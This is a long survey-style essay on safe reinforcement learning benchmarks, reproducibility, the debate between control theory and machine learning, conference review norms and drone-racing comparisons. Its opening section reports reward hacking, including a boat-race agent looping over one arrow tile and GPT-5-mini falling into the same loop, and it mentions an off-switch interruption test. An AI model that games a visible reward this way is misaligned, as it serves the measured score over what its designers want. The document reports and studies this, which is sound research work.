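*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of benchmarks built at DeepMind. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, with a reward that the learner sees and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers want. In the boat race, the learner earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden score counts progress around the track. A boat that moves back and forth over one arrow therefore keeps collecting reward without raising its hidden score.

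The world that tests safe exploration is an island. A robot must reach a goal without touching the water, which would destroy it, even while it is still learning. It can always read its distance to the nearest water. Leike and colleagues trained two deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on all the worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but neither solved the suite satisfactorily.

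Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds and then dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was sometimes unstable. This is a reasonable way to see what an algorithm can typically learn, but it is an odd choice for a safety test, since a safety engineer would most want to look at the discarded runs.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same worlds as text to four language models from 2025. With no training on the task, the models scored between 43.7 and 46.0 on the island, where the maximum is about 45 by the paper's rough estimate. The island is therefore close to solved as a puzzle, but this result is weak evidence about safe exploration, because the models could already read the map and did not have to learn by trial and error. Other worlds remained hard. GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop in the boat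 race, and all four models had negative average scores when the position of a lava lake changed.

A Qwen model scored very well by accident in an environment that tests whether a system leaves its off-switch alone. Its written reasoning showed that it walked into the interruption tile because it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to provide a test closer to robotics than gridworlds, which have four actions and no physics. It has three simulated robots: a point that can turn and drive, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo". Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box at two levels of difficulty, for a total of 18 tasks with constraints. Researchers can debug on nine easier versions without constraints.

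The dangers include hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving "gremlins". The layout changes at random for every run, so the robot can't memorise a safe path. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact counts as one violation. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 violations per run.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures the final policy's reward, its safety cost, and the average safety cost over the whole of training. It ranks every policy that stays within the cost limit above every policy that exceeds it. "AI Safety Gridworlds" instead uses a hidden score, under which an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely.

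Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two widely used RL algorithms that ignore costs, then Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. The averages over all 18 tasks, as percentages of PPO's scores, were:

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
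| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but it broke the limit on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it. Ray and colleagues, who included Joshua Achiam, the lead author of the 2017 CPO paper, state that this contradicts the 2017 result. They blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because they left out a learned predictor of danger that had helped CPO in 2017. They also tuned the settings by hand and used only three random seeds.

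Safety constraints lowered reward on every robot. On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward, even though the robot had learned to walk with PPO.

### Later suites and current scores

Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, in 2023. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for safe RL in continuous control. *GUARD* (2023) also builds on Safety Gym and was designed to bring the major existing algorithms onto one platform. Other suites moved to new settings, including a first-person shooter game in HASARD and operations research problems in SafeOR-Gym.

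The newest benchmark is CRAX, from June 2026. It runs the physics on a graphics processor, and training is up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe RL methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, the simple method from 2019, was the most reliable and kept the limit in 96% of the 24 cases, but it had the highest reward among safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest in eight but broke the limit in 29%. When the robots had to learn from camera images instead of position and distance readings, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

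Wagner and colleagues think that the limit itself is the problem. They argue that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable, and that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm. They set the limit to zero on the hardest level of Safety-Gymnasium and compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten others. These are some of the results for the point robot that has to reach goals:

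| Method | Runs with no violation | Average reward | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

A negative reward means that the robot moved away from its goals overall. SB-TRPO gives a usable compromise, but about a third of its runs contain a violation, and the cost in those runs averages about 56. Averaged over all runs, the cost is about 19, so the same policy would pass under the usual limit of 25. Results were much better on simpler tasks. When a one-legged hopping robot had to stay under a speed limit, almost all of SB-TRPO's runs had no violations. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when anyone deploys their policies.

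### Violations in training, rare disasters and simulated robots

A control theorist can object that these methods learn about danger by encountering it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, expressed the hope that a self-driving car could learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Yet training on a Safety Gym task takes ten million steps for the simpler robots, and a method that stayed exactly at the limit on unsafe steps throughout would still take 250,000 of them. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

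Later work often doesn't score the harm done during training. Eckel and colleagues observe that many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's reward and cost. Wagner and colleagues explicitly exclude safety during training because they assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting. If that assumption holds, the violations hurt nobody, but the finished policy depends on how closely the simulator matches the real machine.

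Averages also hide rare disasters, as in the earlier example of the vehicle's 100 runs. Tomilin and colleagues judge each final policy by 128 test runs, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs would be absent from 88% of batches of that size.

Machine learning researchers can reasonably reply that benchmarks reveal failures a proof can miss, and the best example is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Its theorem guaranteed that every update would come close to satisfying the limit. The proof assumed an exact solution to each optimisation problem, but the code had to estimate and approximate. Researchers could see from the Safety Gym scores that the algorithm broke its limits, without needing to find a mistake in the proof. Anyone can rerun the comparison on the same tasks, which is harder to do with a single laboratory's robot.

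Benchmarks also cover problems for which an engineer can't easily write a model. For example, it is hard to prove a theorem about invariant sets for a robot that senses a cluttered room through distance sensors while objects move on their own. However, the simulator is itself a model. The learner has no access to its equations, but the researchers rely on them just as a control theorist relies on a bound on wind gusts, and they usually don't state how wrong the equations might be.

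Another objection, from within AI safety research, is that constraints may only move the problem of stating what people want, because somebody has to write the cost function and a mistake in it can make the system unsafe. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning a reward from human feedback can also learn a cost. They also expect a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to transfer between tasks better than a reward does. Benchmarks supply the cost function with the task, so their scores don't measure how hard it would be to write.

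Researchers can also test control methods on machine learning benchmarks. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) added safety filters to learners on Safety-Gymnasium. According to the paper, even approximate filters could greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, while the learners matched or beat ordinary constrained RL on the task. This directly addresses the objection about training, although someone still has to build the filter.

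### Random seeds and a very simple competitor

Benchmark scores are only useful if a second laboratory would get the same ranking. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, warned that random variation in the tasks and the methods makes published results hard to interpret. Much of the variation comes from the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. Their most surprising finding, described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), came from running one algorithm ten times with identical settings and ten different seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two averages could look like the results of two different algorithms. Every deep RL paper they reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

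This leaves room for wishful thinking or even dishonesty. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several well-known code collections contained routines that search for the best random seed.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of random seeds affects the uncertainty in safe RL results by training every method with 20 seeds. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in either direction. It shrank to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. The original Safety Gym results used three seeds, and recent work by Wagner and colleagues and by Milosevic and colleagues used five. The large gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appears across 18 tasks, but a small difference on a single task is weak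 evidence that one method is better.

A ranking of safety methods can also depend partly on how well somebody tuned the underlying learner. On a box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1. The setting limits how far the policy can move in an update and has nothing to do with safety, but the change raised the rewards of three safe RL methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader.

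Mania, Guy and Recht raised a more basic doubt in 2018, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They used linear policies, in which each motor command is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and trained them by random search:

1. Pick a random small change to the weights.
2. Run the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
3. Move the weights towards whichever version earned more, by an amount proportional to the difference in reward.

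Mania and colleagues' algorithm raises a weight if, for example, adding 0.1 to it earns 12 points and subtracting 0.1 earns 8. It averages over many such changes and rescales the sensor readings, but uses no neural network and no model. It learned the standard simulated walking and running tasks with about as little experience as the best deep RL methods and at least 15 times less computation. Because each run needed so little computation, Mania and colleagues could repeat the tests with hundreds of seeds, and they found large differences between runs of their own method too.

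Their result shows that high scores on those tasks were weak evidence for the sophisticated methods that had produced them. It doesn't show that deep RL is useless, since a linear policy is very unlikely to be able to steer from camera images. The tasks scored only reward, and Safety Gym's random layouts make it harder for a fixed linear rule to succeed, but safe RL papers could still include a very simple method for comparison.

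### A test for both fields

In 2022 Yuan, Hall and colleagues published safe-control-gym, a benchmark that both control theorists and RL researchers could use. The group included Brunke, Greeff and Schoellig, who had worked on the 2021 review that sorted safety into three levels. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis on the project, describes a single suite of algorithms ranging from control to reinforcement learning.

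The benchmark suite safe-control-gym simulates a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor that moves along one axis or in a vertical plane, both common examples in control courses. They have to hold a position or follow a path. Unlike Safety Gym, the suite also provides the equations of motion in symbolic form, so a predictive controller can plan with them while an RL method ignores them and learns from trials. Users can set limits on positions and commands, add disturbances, and change a machine's mass or length so that the equations are wrong by a known amount. This last option matters most for the dispute between the fields, because it lets researchers test how a controller with a proof behaves once the proof's assumptions fail, and how a learned policy performs on a machine it did not train on.

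The choice of machines still favours control, because good equations for a cart-pole or a quadrotor are easy to find. Safety Gym's cluttered rooms favour RL because good equations for them are hard to find. The two kinds of test have not merged since, and Tomilin and colleagues list model-based methods among the future work for their 2026 benchmark.

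## Public arguments and conferences, 2017 to 2026

Control theorists and machine learning researchers have also argued about evidence in talks, essays and conference rules. These sources show what a few prominent people believed and what some reviewers rewarded, but they are not a survey of either field. Much of the record comes from Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the random-search experiment. Recht came to control from optimisation and machine learning, so some of the sharpest criticism of RL in defence of control came from a machine learning researcher.

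### Does theory have to come first?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted the Test of Time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, according to Synced (2017). Rahimi had prepared the talk with Recht, and they complained that practical success had far outpaced understanding. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a neural network during training. It works very well, but researchers did not understand why.

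Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory in the history of technology. The telescope came before optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

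LeCun also thought that demanding theory first does harm. He said machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because their training was not guaranteed to converge, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. Researchers turned instead to methods with proofs, and LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

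A few days after the talk, Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the two speakers had mainly wanted better experiments, not more theorems. They complained that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks", when it should mean controlled experiments that explain why something works. For example, practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual algorithm can train it. A faster algorithm may then fit the training data better and still do worse on new data. A high score shows that the design and algorithm work well together, but not which of them is responsible for the result.

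The addendum also corrected some of the talk's evidence. One example of unstable training turned out to be a software bug. A rounding change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero.

The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. Recht did not ask anyone to slow down, and LeCun agreed that better understanding was desirable. Adaptive control fits LeCun's account of practice preceding theory quite well, since engineers had the MIT rule in 1958 and the Lyapunov-based repair came in the following decade, but it also shows what can go wrong before the theory arrives.

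LeCun was discussing a guarantee that a training algorithm will settle on good parameters, which is different from a guarantee that the finished controller will keep a vehicle away from a wall. Someone could accept his whole argument about invention and still want a proof before deployment. Neither text addresses what evidence should come before a learned system controls a dangerous machine.

Researchers still use the alchemy metaphor. Kolter (2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes progress in AI as driven by "alchemical" experimentation, but adds that in traditional sciences reliable technology typically emerges from theoretical understanding. This sounds like the reverse of LeCun's history, but the two accounts may be compatible, because a reliable device often comes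 decades after the first working one. Nguyen also distinguishes operational rigour, or ensuring reliable performance in use, from the rigour of scientific explanation. Control engineers mostly ask for operational rigour.

### Recht's test of learned controllers

Six months after the talk, Recht brought the same preference for simple experiments to RL in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018). He defines RL as using past data to improve the future manipulation of a dynamical system, and remarks that a control engineer might object that control theory does exactly this. He wrote the survey to give the two communities a common language, but he also took a side on whether a learner should build a model.

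The test case was the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a control problem with a linear model, a quadratic cost and full measurement of the state. An engineer who knows the model can calculate the best controller exactly. Recht asked how well different methods do when they have to learn about the system from data. The simplest method, nominal control, fits a linear model by least squares and then treats it as exact.

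A single heat source shows the danger. Suppose its temperature error grows by 1% per step without cooling, and the controller is designed with Recht's cost weights, which heavily penalize power use. With the correct model, the standard formula gives a controller that removes about 4.2% of the error per step, so the error shrinks. But if a model estimated from a few noisy measurements wrongly predicts that the error would decay by 5% per step without cooling, the formula gives a controller that removes only about 0.9%. This is less than the natural growth, so the temperature drifts away from its target.

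Recht and several collaborators had developed a remedy called coarse-ID control:

1. Fit a rough model to the data.
2. Estimate how far it might be from the truth, from prior knowledge or with statistical tools.
3. Design a controller that works for every system within that distance.

For the heat source, the third step would make the controller cool harder, in case the error grows by itself after all. This is robust control with an error bound that comes partly from data.

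The survey compares these methods with model-free ones on two small simulated systems. The first is a mass that a force has to move to a target point. The second is a crude model of a data centre with three heat sources that warm each other.

| Method | What it learns | Moving a mass | Cooling three heat sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal control | a model | near optimal after 10 observations | often fails to stabilise the system |
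| Coarse-ID control | a model and its error | not reported | far more reliable at stabilising it |
| Least-squares policy iteration | the value of each action | near optimal after 10 observations | worse than random search |
| Random search | a policy | needs many times more data | far behind the model-based methods |
| Policy gradient | a policy | needs thousands of times more data | far behind the model-based methods |

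Recht argues that methods that fit a model make better use of data because they get more equations from each time step. In a system with d state variables, each step provides d equations for fitting a model, but only one for a method that estimates only future reward. The known error bounds agree with this. For a given accuracy, the data that coarse-ID control needs grows in proportion to d plus the number of commands, while a standard method for estimating the value of a policy needs data in proportion to d². For a machine with 12 state variables and four commands, those numbers are 16 and 144. Recht concedes that comparing two upper bounds proves nothing, since either could be loose, and treats the difference as suggestive.

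Policy gradient methods are also sensitive to shifting every reward by the same amount. They try random variations of an action and multiply each variation by the reward it earned. Suppose a variation of +1 earns 12 points and −1 earns 8. The products are 12 and −8, and their average is 2, so the method correctly moves the action up. If someone subtracts a million from every reward, the products become −999,988 and 999,992. The average is still 2, but it is very hard to detect from a few random trials at a time. In practice researchers subtract an average reward first, and Recht could not get the method to converge without this and another standard adjustment.

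Recht concluded that model-free methods are "sample hungry" and "fail to be safe". Safety here means stability, and the evidence is a three-variable simulation with no limits on temperature. LQR is also the problem where a model is easiest to learn, because the engineer already knows that the model is linear. Recht's defence was that if a complicated method fails on a simple problem, the method probably has a flaw. That is a good reason to investigate the failure, but it is less convincing as a prediction about cluttered rooms or camera images, where nobody knows what form the model should take. Recht also admits in the survey that nominal control, which often failed in the cooling test, seems to work quite well in industry.

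Recht went further in his 2019 slides *From Learning and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, telling an MIT audience that most deep RL algorithms "don't really 'work.'" Learned policies have since beaten champion human pilots at drone racing, so his statement is better evidence of opinion in 2019 than of what RL can do now. He recommended using machine learning for perception and for forecasts inside a predictive controller.

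### What the new theory had added by 2020

Two years after the survey, Recht (2020) played down this line of work in *What We've Learned to Control*. With enough data, the best approach to LQR is to estimate a model and treat it as true, which engineers had been doing since the mid-1960s, for instance to fly satellites. Proving this required new mathematics, but in Recht's words the proof "merely showed" that fifty years of practice was already about as good as possible on this problem, and it brought no one closer to solving new problems in robotics.

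This narrows the claim that theory can make learned control safe, but it doesn't contradict the cooling experiment, where nominal control failed because it had too little data. The theorems showed when an old method works, and the robust version helped most early in learning.

The 2020 essay lists several pressing challenges, beginning with reliability. The best image classifiers of the time gave the right answer first for 88.5% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark, while safe autonomy needs failure rates of around one in a billion. A vehicle can misread many pictures without failing, so its failure rate cannot be inferred from benchmark accuracy alone. Classic control methods also usually assume that measurement errors are Gaussian or stay within a fixed bound, but the errors of learned vision systems do not meet either condition. A proof that relies on the position error never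 exceeding 10 cm is therefore hard to apply to a vehicle that finds its position with a neural network.

Recht also complained that machine learning theorists were neglecting model predictive control. At a workshop, DeepMind had shown a robot that learned to catch a ball in a cup, using a wastepaper basket as the cup. The robot used two cameras and took three days to train. Francesco Borrelli of Berkeley showed a robot that caught the ball in an ordinary toy cup using one camera, basic Newtonian physics and predictive control.

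The contrast rests on two videos with different equipment, and the essay gives no success rates. Borrelli's group had also supplied a model of the physics, while DeepMind's robot had to learn from practice. The demonstrations support Recht's advice to study predictive control more, but they do not show which approach would do better on a task whose physics is hard to model.

Control theorists also drew criticism. Recht called the literature on robust control "encrypted" because it contains a lot of mathematics but few clear statements of why a problem matters or what feedback can't do.

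### Computation against human knowledge

Richard Sutton, who had helped present RL to control engineers in 1991, published the best-known argument on the other side in 2019. *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton argues that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress later levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the system.

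Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton's essay never mentions control theory or safety, so anyone who cites it against model-based control is extending its argument. The extension has some merit, because a hand-written model is a kind of human knowledge, and a controller that relies on one may stop improving once the model's errors dominate. Sutton also warns against building simple ideas about space and objects into AI systems.

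Predictive control is a form of search, and more computation lets it plan further ahead. It therefore partly meets Sutton's criteria for methods that succeed.

The larger problem is that mistakes do more damage in the physical world than in a game. Losing a million games of Go uses only computing power, which gets cheaper every year, while crashing aircraft remains expensive. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, but most physical simulators consist of equations that people wrote down. Sutton's lesson therefore applies best where somebody has already built a good model for the simulator. Even there, his cases compare how well methods perform, and none involves proving that a rare disaster won't happen. Recht made a related objection in 2020, writing that researchers should stop taking their cues from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because games are not the real world.

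### A driver and an engineer

Some researchers proposed a division of labour instead. *The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares RL to a racing driver and robust control to the team's engineer. John Doyle, whose 1978 counterexample had exposed a weakness in optimal control, wrote it with three colleagues. The paper suggests that RL might act as the driver even in safety-critical applications. Robust control would then help to design the machine, including its sensors and actuators, and to diagnose the cause when performance drops.

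Their experiment uses a system with two state variables and one command u, which pushes both of them equally:

x₁⁺ = (1 + α)·x₁ + u + w₁  
x₂⁺ = x₂ + u + w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are random disturbances and α sets the difficulty. At α = 0 the command moves both variables by the same amount, so it can't change the gap between them. With the disturbances in the experiment, the gap would typically reach about 5.7 after 100 steps, whatever the controller did. At α = 8 the first variable grows ninefold at each step without control. Bernat and colleagues compared α = 0.02, 0.6 and 8. The best possible cost was roughly ten times higher at 0.02 and 8 than at 0.6.

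They trained a model-free policy gradient method and a model-based method, which fitted a linear model and treated it as true. With enough data, both came close to the best possible controller in all three cases. But an engineer who watched only the model-free learner at α = 0.02 would see a high cost and might blame the algorithm, when the machine actually needed a second actuator. The engineer could find this problem with the fitted model, using a standard calculation of how strongly the command can influence each direction of motion.

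With little data, some fitted models predicted a cost below the true minimum, which no controller can achieve. Many of the controllers with the lowest predicted costs at this stage made the real system unstable, so the predictions were a poor guide to choosing a controller.

Bernat and colleagues call the study a tentative early exploration, and it supports a narrower claim than the analogy suggests. Diagnosing the machine requires a model, but the controller doesn't have to use that model. Someone could record data from a model-free learner and fit a model separately. Bernat and colleagues hope to extend this kind of diagnosis to model-free methods.

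A course handout from MIT makes a similar comparison. It says that reinforcement learning performs better on average but "can fail catastrophically", while classical control offers provable guarantees and controllers that people can interpret. *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning*, an invited talk at NeurIPS 2020, argued that learning systems contain feedback loops, which control theorists know how to analyse. Its abstract also said that feedback control had achieved "super-human performance" for decades.

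### Recht's complaint about both fields in 2026

By March 2026 Recht had become sceptical of both approaches. Recht's *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), a blog post that accompanied a graduate lecture, caricatures both groups. It describes AI researchers as people who "just do stuff" and fix the bugs later, expecting systems to become more robust as they become more capable. It describes control theorists as wanting everyone to learn advanced operator theory before building anything.

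The jokes rest on an argument about optimisation, the foundation of both fields. Most problems with many steps are too hard to solve exactly, so RL has to approximate, and nobody can be sure that the result solves the original problem. Imperfect measurements add to the difficulty. Complexity theorists class the general problem as PSPACE-complete at best, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Some versions are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

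That leaves LQR, which is easy to solve and tolerates model errors. But when a controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, that tolerance can vanish, as Doyle's counterexample shows. Robust control addresses this but is difficult and seldom taught. Recht writes that in practice robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, and that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor".

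The complexity results concern the hardest cases, and an engineer rarely needs an exact optimum. A controller that stays within its limits but uses 10% more fuel than necessary is usually good enough. The post is more persuasive about the consequences of accepting an inexact solution. If the optimiser has not solved the stated problem, theorems about the optimal solution provide little information about the engineer's actual controller, so other evidence is needed.

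This is a noticeable change from 2018, when Recht looked to robust optimisation with statistical error bounds for safe learning. The post contains no new data, so it shows only a change in one researcher's emphasis. It also says in passing that people in AI safety want to make AI safe by spending billions on a superintelligent one. That description fits some laboratories better than the many safety researchers who oppose building such a system.

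### How L4DC began

During these arguments, several of the people involved set up a conference, Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC), which first met at MIT on 30 and 31 May 2019. The organisers were Recht, Ali Jadbabaie and Pablo Parrilo of MIT, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, and Melanie Zeilinger of ETH Zurich, who had worked on predictive safety filters. The US National Science Foundation and research offices of the Air Force, Navy and Army sponsored it. In MIT News' *IDSS hosts inaugural Learning for Dynamics and Control conference*, Recht says that researchers from the different communities had "all converged on a very similar set of research problems".

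According to the founding statement on L4DC's website, both fields had to change. Control theory was rooted in model-based design, and large amounts of data would require rethinking "the foundations of our discipline". Machine learning had to get beyond pattern recognition. The word "our" suggests that a control theorist wrote the sentence. By 2025 the organisers had changed "our discipline" to "the discipline".

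The first L4DC programme listed 19 invited talks (L4DC, 2019). Three had "safe" or "safety" in the title, including one on safe exploration by Andreas Krause, a co-author of SafeOpt. Sergey Levine, a leading deep RL researcher, spoke on "Robots That Learn By Doing". Russ Tedrake of MIT spoke on "why I (still) like F=ma", and Kolter on making "the networks you hate obey the constraints you love". According to MIT News, everyone the organisers invited accepted, and Jadbabaie reported that the largest room in the building stayed full to the end.

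The L4DC organisers planned the second meeting for Berkeley in June 2020 and asked for six-page papers. The seventh, at the University of Michigan in June 2025, lasted three days, with a day of tutorials and a ten-page limit for papers. The announcements show that L4DC continued and grew longer, but they give no submission or attendance figures, so they don't show how many people from each field took part.

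The organisers evidently still worried about the mix of fields. In the call for papers for L4DC's *7th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference* (2025), they asked participants not to take on the role of pinpointing flaws in other people's work during the conference. Otherwise, they warned, people may retreat to their own fields and form "separate sub-clusters". This is a sensible way to keep newcomers, but an odd request in a subject where a colleague can often help most by finding the gap between a proof and an experiment.

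### What reviewers ask for

The closest comparison is the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), which brings together robotics and machine learning. Its rules favour physical robots. The *Call for Papers* (2024) encouraged authors to report experiments on real robots, and the *Call for Demos* (2025) required at least one physical robot in every demonstration. CoRL's most detailed statement on this is the *Instruction for Reviewers* (2026).

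| | L4DC, 2025 | CoRL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | machine learning, control and optimisation, mainly for real-time processes | learning for physical robots |
| Theorems | long proofs may go in a linked supplement | welcome if relevant to robot learning |
| Simulation | no stated rule | acceptable if realistic and clearly relevant |
| Hardware | no stated rule | the strongest evidence for methods aimed at robots |
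| Reviewers know who the authors are | yes | no |

L4DC reviewers base their decisions only on the ten submitted pages, so they can accept a theorem without checking a long proof. Even closer review can miss errors, as it did with the mistake in Lunardi and colleagues' 2024 proof. The advantage of the short format is that authors have to explain the idea of a result concisely to readers from another field.

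CoRL tells reviewers to be sceptical of strong claims about the real world that rest only on simulation. A realistic driving simulator can show relevance to real robots, but the simulated cheetah and humanoid, long-standing RL benchmarks, can't do so by themselves. CoRL's examples of work to reject include a general result on how much data an algorithm needs, because it contains no robotics, and a search algorithm for model-based planning, because it contains no learning. Recht's LQR theorems would probably be rejected for lack of robotics, and the toy-cup robot, as Recht described it, might be rejected for lack of learning.

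These rules correct one weakness of benchmark research by drawing attention to whether a result holds on a real machine, but they don't make a hardware trial evidence of safety. The instructions don't mention safety or set a minimum number of runs. They do require a limitations section that honestly discusses assumptions and failure modes, which would be the natural place to disclose that an experiment used a different algorithm from the one in the proof.

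CoRL prefers reviewers who have published at least three first-author papers at major venues. Its examples of such venues include the robotics conference Robotics: Science and Systems and machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, but no control conference or journal. Control theorists can qualify through a "complementary" field, but a paper whose main contribution is a stability proof may still go to reviewers who rarely check such proofs.

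For the main control meetings, the Conference on Decision and Control and the American Control Conference, the evidence is testimony from insiders. Vernade and colleagues remark on the value that control researchers place on formal certificates, but they are describing a habit of the field rather than a written rule for reviewers.

The available counts of published work can't show whether L4DC or CoRL changed the kind of evidence that researchers publish, though counts would be a better guide than impressions. The existing ones cover narrow areas. Wachi and colleagues tabulated safe RL methods, for example, and Stenger and colleagues reviewed hardware tuning studies, but neither group sampled papers from the conferences.

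## Experiments that set learned controllers against model-based ones

Recht compared videos of two different ball-catching robots. Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison, because a learned controller and a model-based one can race the same aircraft through the same gates. Researchers have run several such comparisons since 2023, some on real drones instead of in simulated safety suites. The learned controllers' lead has shrunk as the comparisons have become more even.

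### Swift against three champions

In June 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and the races. The track had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The pilots, who included the world champions of two international leagues, had a week to practise.

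Swift relied on its own camera and motion sensors. One neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera image, and a Kalman filter used them to correct the drone's estimate of its position. A second, small network, the policy, was the only part trained with reinforcement learning. It turned the estimate into commands for thrust and rotation, which a conventional feedback controller converted into motor signals.

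Training took 50 minutes in a simulator. The reward function added points for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, and deducted points for a crash. Kaufmann and colleagues then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and measured the simulator's errors in modelling the drone's motion and its position estimates. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

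Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent and two from being slower. It therefore lost 8 of its 25 races through collisions, a rate that is acceptable for a racing champion but would be far too high for a delivery drone.

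Kaufmann and colleagues list other weaknesses. A human pilot can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Its vision could fail if the lighting changed. It also took no account of its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it had a clear lead. In a commentary quoted by Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon adds that such a system would still have to master wind and less clearly defined gates.

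The races compared Swift with people. Kaufmann and colleagues used simulations to compare it with control theory, mainly with a predictive controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With perfect measurements and simple physics, this controller had the fastest lap. Once the simulation included realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, neither it nor two simpler learned policies could complete a lap. But only Swift had trained on the real flight data, so Kaufmann and colleagues call the comparison "not entirely fair". They repeated the noisy test after giving every method the same model of the noise. The other methods got further round the track, but only Swift finished reliably.

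### A better objective or a better optimiser?

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, made the comparison with control theory their main subject. They tested three controllers:

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest path in advance, with a time attached to each point, and uses model predictive control (MPC) to follow it.
- Contouring control also uses MPC and a reference path, but it chooses its own timing. It trades progress along the path against distance from it.
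- The RL policy has no reference path and earns reward for approaching the next gate.

All three relied on the same simple model of the drone. The tests used that model, then a more realistic simulator, and finally a real drone, with 36 motion-capture cameras tracking its position. Romero had led the earlier work on contouring control, so the baseline drew on expert knowledge of the method.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
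|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

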